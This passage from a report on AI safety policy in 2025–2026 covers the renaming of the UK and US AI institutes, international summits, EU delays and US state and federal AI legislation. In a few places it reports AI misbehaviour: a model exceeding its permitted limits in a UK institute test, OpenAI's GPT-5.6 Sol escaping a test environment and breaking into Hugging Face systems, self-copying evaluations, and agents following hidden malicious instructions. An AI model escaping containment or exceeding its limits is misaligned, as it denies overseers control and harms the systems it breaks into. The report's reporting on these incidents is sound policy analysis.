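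The wider agenda probably reflected what most governments wanted. A meeting of more than 80 countries is unlikely to spend two days on catastrophic risk, as a meeting of 28 chosen for their interest in frontier AI can. But the few countries whose companies could cause a catastrophe no longer had a meeting where that risk was the main subject. In New Delhi, the signatories called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI through voluntary initiatives. Leading companies also made new commitments there, to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Both are useful, but neither specifies when a company should stop developing or deploying a model.

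### Why the US and UK refused to sign in Paris

Vice President Vance's speech in Paris is the best guide to the American refusal, because the US delegation gave no detailed public explanation. Vance said he had not come to talk about safety and told the other leaders that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about ...". He said power plants and chip factories would win it. He warned that heavy regulation could kill a young industry, criticised European rules on technology, and made the same charge of regulatory capture as Andreessen and Horowitz. He added that safety concerns would not all go "out the window", but offered no plan for dealing with them.

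The British government gave a different reason. Its spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. Britain complained that the text was too vague about dangers, while Vance objected to much of the effort to regulate them, a difference that Startups Magazine obscured by attributing both refusals to concerns about security and governance. British ministers denied that they were following Washington, but they were hoping for a trade deal with the new administration at the time, so the denial is hard to take entirely at face value. Still, Britain's objection had some merit, since the Paris text offered little to a government concerned mainly about biological weapons or cyberattacks.

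By the New Delhi summit, the United States had adopted a friendlier tone but was no less opposed to international rules. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, led the delegation and urged other countries to reject "global governance" of AI, which he associated with "bureaucracies and centralized control". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists what he offered instead: packages of American technology for export, new financing through the World Bank and other lenders, and Peace Corps volunteers to help install the technology. Only one item resembled safety work, a plan for secure standards for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. The United States signed the New Delhi declaration, probably because it contained so little that the administration opposed.

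### Britain's institute

Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech, that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", which was hard to reconcile with the rest of the announcement.

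Rachovitsa considers the change a serious loss. She distinguishes security, which protects systems and people from hostile actors, from safety, which also covers unintended harm. She notes that the institute replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials and dropped references to unequal outcomes. She argues that a risk nobody studies will remain speculative, so a government that funds research only on proven dangers can make the other dangers look unproven. This is a good argument, and it applies to loss of control as much as to discrimination.

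But she goes too far in writing that both institutes now focus only on security risks. In April 2025, two months after the name change, British researchers published a set of tests for whether models could copy themselves without permission. That July, the institute started a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which aims to make models do what their developers intend. The AI Security Institute also lists a large study, published in *Science*, of what makes conversational AI persuasive, although Rachovitsa had feared that the new agenda left little room for work on human influence. Some of the persuasion research may have begun before February 2025, but the institute did not abandon it. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) examines why a model exceeded its permitted limits during one of the institute's own tests, and treats this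 as a failure of alignment, with no hostile actor involved.

The budget also suggests continuity. DSIT (2025), the government's science and technology department, planned £66 million for the institute in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, and said the money was meant "to maintain current operations". That was a cut of 9% before inflation, but ministers were not closing the institute down. Its technical staff had meanwhile grown to more than 100.

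In October 2026, after security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing, the British government promised an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This will raise the institute's planned budget by half if the Treasury spreads it over the same four years. Ministers presented the money as part of a plan for growth. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised to bring the opportunities of AI to "every postcode" and help British AI firms expand, as well as protect the country from threats.

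### The American institute

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's director left in February 2025, its staff did not travel to Paris with Vance, and reports of coming layoffs at NIST made its survival uncertain. In March, NIST told the institute's partner scientists to drop safety and fairness from their expected skills and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". The revised agreement left out earlier wording on tools to trace the origin of content and label synthetic media. Because the institute's consortium was so large, the instructions reached far more people than the institute employed.

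On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name, CAISI. He said people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and that standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had never had the power to regulate. CAISI would be the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing and would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies.

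Demonstrable risk is a narrow category if officials read it strictly. A controlled test can demonstrate that a model helps a novice with a pathogen, but it is harder to demonstrate in advance that people would lose control of a much more capable future model. NIST (2026) gave five focus areas for CAISI in March 2026: spreading AI through the economy, shaping international conditions in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. At least three of these concern commercial or national advantage, and none mentions unintended harm.

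The published tests changed in the same direction. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results. CAISI's first major published evaluation, in September 2025, covered models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI found that agents built on them were on average twelve times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. This is real safety research that matters to anyone who uses DeepSeek's models, and it also supported the administration's trade policy. Tests of American models continued with less publicity. Also in September, OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two serious weaknesses in its ChatGPT agent, which the company fixed.

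CAISI kept its access to Anthropic and OpenAI under their 2024 agreements after the change of name. Tanner and colleagues report that it signed agreements on testing before release with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Its role in the federal government grew further that year, and it was later renamed again.

CAISI's budget stayed small. Congress allocated it $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which House members asked for full funding of NIST's AI work. The British institute's £60 million is about $80 million at the October 2026 exchange rate. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who sponsored a bill to write CAISI into law, said CAISI probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

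The administration's 2027 budget request would raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million while cutting NIST as a whole to $854 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The cut to NIST is more than a quarter, excluding projects that members of Congress had added. Given the increase, officials probably did not mean to let the centre die. They justified it by "marketplace dominance" over foreign competitors, and the planned work included tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats. Congress was still working on the budget in June.

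| | UK institute before February 2025 | UK institute since | US institute before June 2025 | CAISI since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Severe misuse, loss of control, effects on society | Security and crime; alignment research continues; no focus on bias | Safety science, testing and guidance | Voluntary tests for demonstrable risks; American competitiveness |
| Budget | Began with the taskforce's £100 million | £66 million in 2025–26, then £60 million a year, plus £120 million promised in 2026 | About $10 million a year | $10–11 million in 2026; $28 million requested for 2027 |
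| Staff | Two dozen researchers in early 2024 | More than 100 technical staff | A small team and about 280 consortium members | Still a small team |
| Published tests | Joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | Cyber, self-copying and persuasion studies | The same joint tests | Mainly Chinese models at first |
| Company agreements | Voluntary access to leading models | Research partnerships, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Anthropic and OpenAI | Also Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |

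International cooperation suffered more than either institute's own testing. The institutes had formed a network in 2024 to run joint testing exercises. Rachovitsa reports that the United States stayed out of the second and third exercises, which Britain helped lead, and that other members rejected an American and British proposal to rename the network. The head of South Korea's institute responded to the pressure by saying that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". The other members had given in by December 2025, when the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became a network for "advanced AI measurement, evaluation and science".

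### A dispute over unreleased models

The British institute could test unreleased models only because American companies chose to share them, and in September 2026 Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before release. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of Anthropic's models. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations had the model and that it was working with the US government to expand access.

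Politico explained the decision two weeks later, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) linked the request to the administration's growing concern about what capable models could do in cyberattacks.

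That concern was reasonable, because a government will want to patch its own computers before many people have a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software. But this justifies only a short delay, and it applies less to a close ally's testing institute than to ordinary customers. The official also said that the US had followed this policy with "every new frontier model", which is hard to reconcile with the institute's earlier access to Anthropic's models, unless the Americans had finished their earlier tests too quickly for anyone to notice a delay.

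In October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately confirmed it to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). According to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the institute announced on 2 December that two OpenAI models had completed its hardest cybersecurity test, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. This result is consistent with restored access, but an institute can also test models that are already on sale.

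The episode showed that the British institute was vulnerable even with its own government's support. Ministers had kept its staff and were about to increase its budget, but a foreign government still took away its access to a major model for several weeks. A British law requiring developers to submit models for testing would have given the institute a stronger claim to access, but it might also have led American companies to delay releases in Britain, and the White House could still have objected.

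### Europe's delays

The European Union also retreated, although its most important rules for frontier models survived. In September 2022 the European Commission had proposed an AI liability directive to help people suing over harm caused by AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, they could also have presumed that a company's breach of its legal duties had caused the harm, unless the company showed otherwise. This would have helped claimants who could not prove the connection because they could not see inside the system.

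The Commission announced on 11 February 2025, the day Vance spoke in Paris, that it planned to withdraw its proposed AI liability directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Officials denied that they had yielded to American pressure. The timing is weak evidence that they had, since the Commission prepares its annual work programme well in advance, and several member states and many companies had disliked the directive for years. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal that October and has not replaced it. A revised product liability law, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software and helps claimants with evidence in a similar way to the directive. It covers only part of what the directive would have, because it allows claims for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination.

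The EU delayed parts of its AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, but kept the law in force. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, moving the main date from August 2026 to December 2027. These systems include software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, so the delay mostly affects protection against the present harms that critics had accused the altruists of neglecting. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU completed the package in 2026 and that the act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August as planned.

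Separate duties apply to the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines. European politicians could have suspended these duties by passing an amendment through Parliament and the member states, but they used the Omnibus to delay other parts of the law instead.

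### Geneva, the G20 and a British return

By 2026 several forums were competing for the role that the Bletchley summit had briefly held. In June the G7 leaders met AI executives over lunch in Évian and adopted declarations on children's safety and other subjects. The declarations did not mention the G7's own earlier scheme for companies to report how they manage AI risks. The same month, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI for growth. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization.

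All 193 UN member states took part in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, a first for an international meeting on AI. The UN's scientific panel, led by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented a report that brought severe risk back to governments' attention. It found that the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The panel argued that clear evidence may arrive too late for governments to act on it, but it made no recommendations because its leaders thought they would politicize the evidence. Some participants in a later discussion found the Geneva talks abstract. The United States took part only at working level, and the dialogue's mandate covers just one more meeting, in New York in May 2027.

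American officials had more success with the G20, a group of major economies that the United States chaired in 2026. At a two-day meeting, all its members, including China and Russia, endorsed the non-binding Carolina Principles, which encourage governments to regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new regulators and work closely with industry when they evaluate new technology. The unanimity shows how far the official consensus had moved since Bletchley, though agreement was fairly easy because most members had not planned to do what the principles discourage. As of 5 December, national leaders had not adopted the principles, which they were due to consider at their summit at Doral, near Miami, later that month.

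Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, wants a different kind of agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI, and proposed a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check how developers manage the risks, and bad actors do not get access to AI. The institute was to publish proposals for international standards before the Miami meeting.

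The compact does not strictly contradict the Carolina Principles, since independent experts need not belong to a new regulator. But it depends on countries that have shown little interest in outside checks. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. China signed the statements at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but not the ministers' statement in Seoul, which came closest to setting limits. Its signature on a vague text would therefore be weak evidence that it would accept a precise one.

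### A loss, or a protective change of label

The British institute mostly changed only its name. Largely the same researchers went on running much the same tests, with similar money and access. The institute lost its work on bias, which matters to the people whom biased systems harm, but it kept the research on severe risk that the altruists had cared about most. The new name may even have helped, because a government under pressure from Vance could defend a security institute more easily than one whose name he had just mocked.

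The American case is more mixed. CAISI kept its company agreements, tested models throughout 2025 and gained partners the next year. It also withdrew from joint tests with allies, published mostly about Chinese models and told outside scientists to remove safety from their job descriptions. It is hard to know what would have happened under the old name, but closure was a realistic possibility in early 2025. The administration had already revoked the order that gave the institute several of its duties and was cutting staff across the government. If the institute would otherwise have closed, the new name saved most of its ability to test for weapons and cyberattack risks, though it lost its work on less politically convenient ones.

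The summits support this reading much less, because their content changed along with their titles. Companies made no new promises at the summits after Seoul to stop at a dangerous level of capability, and the ministers' plan for shared thresholds lapsed at the Paris summit. Keeping the word "safety" would not have helped if governments did not intend to set limits. The network's joint tests and Bengio's reports continued, which suggests that scientific cooperation survives a loss of political interest better than diplomatic commitments do.

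Events in late 2026 also suggest that the British institute had not narrowed its attention to hostile actors alone. On 30 November, after ministers became worried about losing control of AI, it published a letter on that danger at Burnham's request. Its researchers warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods and said there was no reliable proof that these methods would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

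## The contest over state AI laws and federal preemption, 2025 to 2026

While the federal government retreated from AI safety, American states kept passing binding rules for AI, and much of the technology industry asked Congress to stop them. Congress can do so through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. The federal law can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. Congress can also impose a moratorium, which bars states from regulating for some years, with or without federal rules to replace theirs.

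Supporters of a federal ceiling on state AI laws argue that a company can't sensibly train one model for New York and another for California, so the strictest large state in effect sets the rule for everyone, including people who never voted for its legislators. This argument is stronger against laws that conflict than against laws that merely overlap. A company that must report an accident to New York within three days and to California within fifteen can satisfy both by reporting to each within three days. Opponents of preemption also pointed out that in 2025 Congress had no federal law on frontier models to replace the state laws.

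### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. It contained a ten-year ban on states enforcing laws that regulated AI. Putting the ban in a budget bill meant that it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, but Senate rules require each provision of such a bill to affect federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a funding condition. States that regulated AI would lose access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure (Insurance Journal, 2025). California could have afforded to lose its share, which would be $10 million if the fund were split evenly among the states, but opponents feared that the wording also endangered older and much larger broadband grants.

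Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, became the decisive opponent. Her state, home to the country music industry, had passed a law against AI imitations of singers' voices. She first agreed with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws on children's safety and artists' likenesses, then abandoned the deal on 30 June. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids", according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Section 230 shields online platforms from much of the liability for what their users post. Early the next morning the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

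The vote count makes the opposition look more solid than it was. Cruz himself voted to strike the provision once the deal had collapsed. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so four Republicans would have been enough to strike it. The budget bill then passed 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. One more Republican defection would have defeated it. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that striking the moratorium removed a major obstacle for some conservatives who disliked voting for it. Republican leaders who cared far more about taxes than about AI had good reason to drop the moratorium.

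Members of the winning coalition wanted different things. Blackburn spoke of parents trying to protect their children, while Cantwell spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and consumer protection. State legislators were defending their own powers, and StateScoop reported that many celebrated the vote as a win for state autonomy. Artists wanted control of their voices and faces. Erie News Now's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* also lists technology workers and academics among the opponents.

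Safety advocates also campaigned against the moratorium, which at ten years could have covered the whole period they worried about most. But Blackburn and Cantwell did not base their public case on extinction or frontier models, and no state yet had a law aimed at catastrophic risk. Safety advocates would almost certainly have lost on their own, and they probably contributed some organisation and expertise to a fight that parents, artists and state officials would have won without them.

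### The defence bill and Executive Order 14365

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, this time by seeking to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Trump publicly asked for a single federal standard. State attorneys general and legislators from both parties objected again, and in early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said his party would look for another way to pass preemption. It had now failed twice in six months in a Congress controlled by the president's party.

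Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. A president cannot override a state law by order, so he gave federal officials several ways to put pressure on states:

- The attorney general was to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to identify burdensome state laws within 90 days. States with such laws could lose some of the remaining federal broadband money, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants.
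- The communications and trade regulators were to consider whether federal standards or existing federal law could displace state rules.
- Trump's advisers were to draft a law that would preempt state AI laws that conflicted with his policy of a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

The proposed law was to exempt state rules on children's safety, most state rules on data centres, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions applied only to the advisers' draft, so the task force could still sue over a children's safety law. They show that the White House had learned from the summer, when concern for children's safety helped defeat the moratorium. The draft did not exempt state laws on catastrophic risk.

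The legal grounds for overriding state AI laws were uncertain. Lawyers expected the government or companies to argue that mandatory safety reports violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak, or that state rules burden interstate commerce. The commerce argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farmers in other states. Conditions on federal grants raised a different problem, because Congress controls federal spending and had twice declined to pass preemption.

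The Justice Department announced its task force on 9 January 2026, but the main state laws on frontier models survived. California's took effect on 1 January, and New York's governor signed her state's eight days after Trump's order. In July the sponsors of a federal bill were still drafting a clause to override both laws, which they would probably not have needed if the order had worked. The order may have discouraged legislators in other states from proposing bills, but that would be difficult to detect.

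### What California kept from SB 1047

Scott Wiener introduced SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in January 2025, and Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September, a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 was the first American statute aimed at catastrophic risk from AI. Under the act, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

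| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in computing | Over 10^26 FLOP; most duties need over $500 million in revenue |
| Severe harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Safety plan | Written protocol with required contents; redacted copy published | Published framework, which the developer must follow |
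| Risk assessment | Required before release, with records others could repeat | Developers publish summaries of their assessments |
| Dangerous models | No release or internal use if the risk was unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer had to be able to stop all copies it controlled | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None; developers disclose their use of outside evaluators |
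| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, sooner if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Mainly employees who work on safety risks; anonymous channels at large developers |
| Fines | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need for harm |
| Cloud customers | Operators had to identify large ones | No requirement |
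| Public computing | Plan for CalCompute | Plan for CalCompute |

Wiener had removed most of the provisions that let the state judge a model's safety and kept those that required companies to tell the state and the public what they were doing. This approach followed the expert report that Newsom had commissioned. It also suited the largest developers, most of which had promised at the Seoul summit to publish similar frameworks. SB 53 makes such a promise enforceable, since a large developer that departs from its published framework now breaks California law.

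Under SB 53, a company can still write an undemanding framework and follow it. The fines are also small. A laboratory that spent $150 million on computing could have faced a first fine of $15 million under SB 1047, plus damages. A single violation of SB 53 carries a fine of at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in sales. But the attorney general can seek a fine before a disaster or near-disaster occurs, which fixes one of the main weaknesses of SB 1047 after its August amendments.

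The reporting duty has a larger gap, because SB 53 treats stolen weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured. A company that discovers a foreign intelligence service has copied its best model may therefore not have to report the theft to California, although the theft could matter for years. SB 1047 would have required the company to report it.

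### New York's RAISE Act, before and after the governor

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored it. Bores was soon running for Congress, and an industry-backed super PAC opposed him. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul for the rest of the year. She proposed replacing nearly all of the bill's text with that of California's AI law. The legislators resisted, and the two sides agreed on California's law with some stricter provisions added. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December on condition that the legislature would amend it.

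| Provision | As passed in June 2025 | As signed, with the agreed amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Dangerous models | No deployment if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban |
| Safety plan | Written protocol | Published framework describing measures "in detail" |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
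| Oversight | No dedicated office | New office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by developers |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 in most respects, with the same thresholds of computing power and revenue and the same condition that stolen weights or a loss of control must cause death or injury. New York's new office may be the act's most useful addition, because it will have staff whose job is to read the companies' filings and publish a yearly report on AI safety. Under SB 53, incident reports go to California's emergency services agency, which has many other duties.

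The governor cut the maximum fines by 90% and removed the only provision that could have kept a dangerous model off the market. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the revised bill, and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, wanted Congress to follow the two states' example. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but the state law it supported at the end of 2025 mostly required what the company was already doing.

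California returned to the question of independent auditing in September 2026. On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813, under which a state agency will designate and regulate independent verification organisations, expert bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria. He also signed AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and requires them to be objective and independent of the companies they assess. SB 53 does not require developers to hire an auditor, so the new laws do more to improve audits than to increase their number. Legislators were evidently more willing to threaten large penalties over harm to children than over catastrophes. Laws on children's use of chatbots, which Newsom signed on 10 September, allow fines of up to $1 million per child for companies that courts find guilty of harming children.

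### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

In Congress, supporters of preemption began to offer federal rules in exchange. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in early June 2026. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Large frontier developers would have had to hire independent verification organisations, licensed by the federal testing centre CAISI, to check whether they were controlling catastrophic risks. State attorneys general would have helped enforce the federal rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also included a voluntary federal programme for testing models and a duty to disclose mass layoffs linked to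 AI.

The draft left some doubt about which state laws would survive. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law requiring AI companies to disclose summaries of their training data, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said the wording could also preempt SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. Such uncertainty is a serious defect in a preemption clause, because companies and states would have spent much of the three years arguing about it in court.

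Industry groups, labour groups and civil society all objected to the draft. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", and a House Democratic commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance. He wanted Congress to fix it rather than drop it.

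### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan replaced the draft seven weeks later with the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill with stricter duties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish and follow a safety framework that met federal minimum requirements, and pay for an annual audit. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, would need an independent verification organisation to assess it continuously.

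These tiers cover a different set of companies than California's revenue test. A laboratory with $100 million in sales that has spent $3 billion on AI would be exempt from most of SB 53 but count as large under the federal bill. A company with $600 million in sales and $700 million in AI spending would need a safety framework under California's law but only the basic reports under the federal bill. A laboratory that spends billions before it sells anything would fall outside the upper tiers of both, which seems a mistake if the danger comes from the model rather than its sales.

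The bill would close the gap in the state laws by counting stolen weights and loss of control as incidents even if nobody was hurt. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on LessWrong, the sponsors also shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Read literally, the state laws would probably not have required a report, because nobody was killed or injured.

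The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If a verifier found, for example, that an unreleased model could help novices make a nerve agent and that its safeguards did not work, and judged the risk imminent, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, then a final order lasting 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating the order could cost $10 million per violation per day. Ordinary breaches of the act could cost $1 million per violation per day, so a breach lasting a month could cost about $30 million, thirty times California's maximum for one violation.

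In exchange, states could no longer set their own rules for developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States would keep general laws, rules for companies that use AI, and protections for minors.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, objected that this override had no expiry date, whereas the June draft's would have lasted three years. It also objected that developers themselves would decide whether a dangerous model's benefits outweighed its risks before releasing it. That is a fair description of the test, although the verifier and the emergency orders provide some check. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, had criticised the June draft but praised the bill's narrower preemption and stronger audits in a statement published by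 Capitol Releases.

This bill's duties and fines mostly exceed those of the states, so the usual complaint that Congress would replace strong state laws with weak federal ones does not apply. The better objection is that states could not respond with stricter rules of their own if federal officials later licensed lax verifiers or refused to issue emergency orders. The sponsors partly answered this by letting state attorneys general enforce the reporting and auditing duties, but states still could not make those duties stricter.

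### The autumn bills

The summer's incidents led to more proposals. According to the newsletter The Framework (2026), Ted Lieu, who had said in 2024 that he needed to know what harm Congress was trying to prevent, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act with a Republican colleague days after the Hugging Face break-in. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their September 2025 bill. It would require the most powerful developers to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

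The most surprising negotiator was Cruz, who in September was working on a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. According to people cited in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, the senators were responding mainly to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that they were considering a duty of care that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The bill would also have let the government block unsafe models. Both ideas resemble the parts of SB 1047 that California and New York had left out, but the draft would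 have overridden state laws too, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a wide group of other organisations wrote to the Senate asking for mandatory government standards, compulsory independent audits, and a federal floor that let states go further. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, but also Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies. All endorsed the statement that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The public campaign against the moratorium a year earlier had relied much more on arguments about children, consumers and states' rights. Everett and Gold (2026) reported that the bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by late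 September.

After the midterm elections, three House members took up the idea of a federal floor. On 19 November, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The outline proposed safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and a limited emergency power to stop dangerous models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs calling the plan "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy wanted room for Utah's own safeguards, so concern for states' rights was again helping the safety advocates. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

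| Proposal | Main sponsors | Latest step by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley and Blumenthal | Introduced in September 2025; sponsors sought a vote in September 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte and Trahan | Discussion draft of June; replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Obernolte and Trahan | With House committees since 23 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | Introduced in July |
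| Senate safety bill | Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune | Talks stalled in late September |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Outline of 19 November; no bill text yet |

Congress had enacted none of them. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire.

### Whether the campaign backfired

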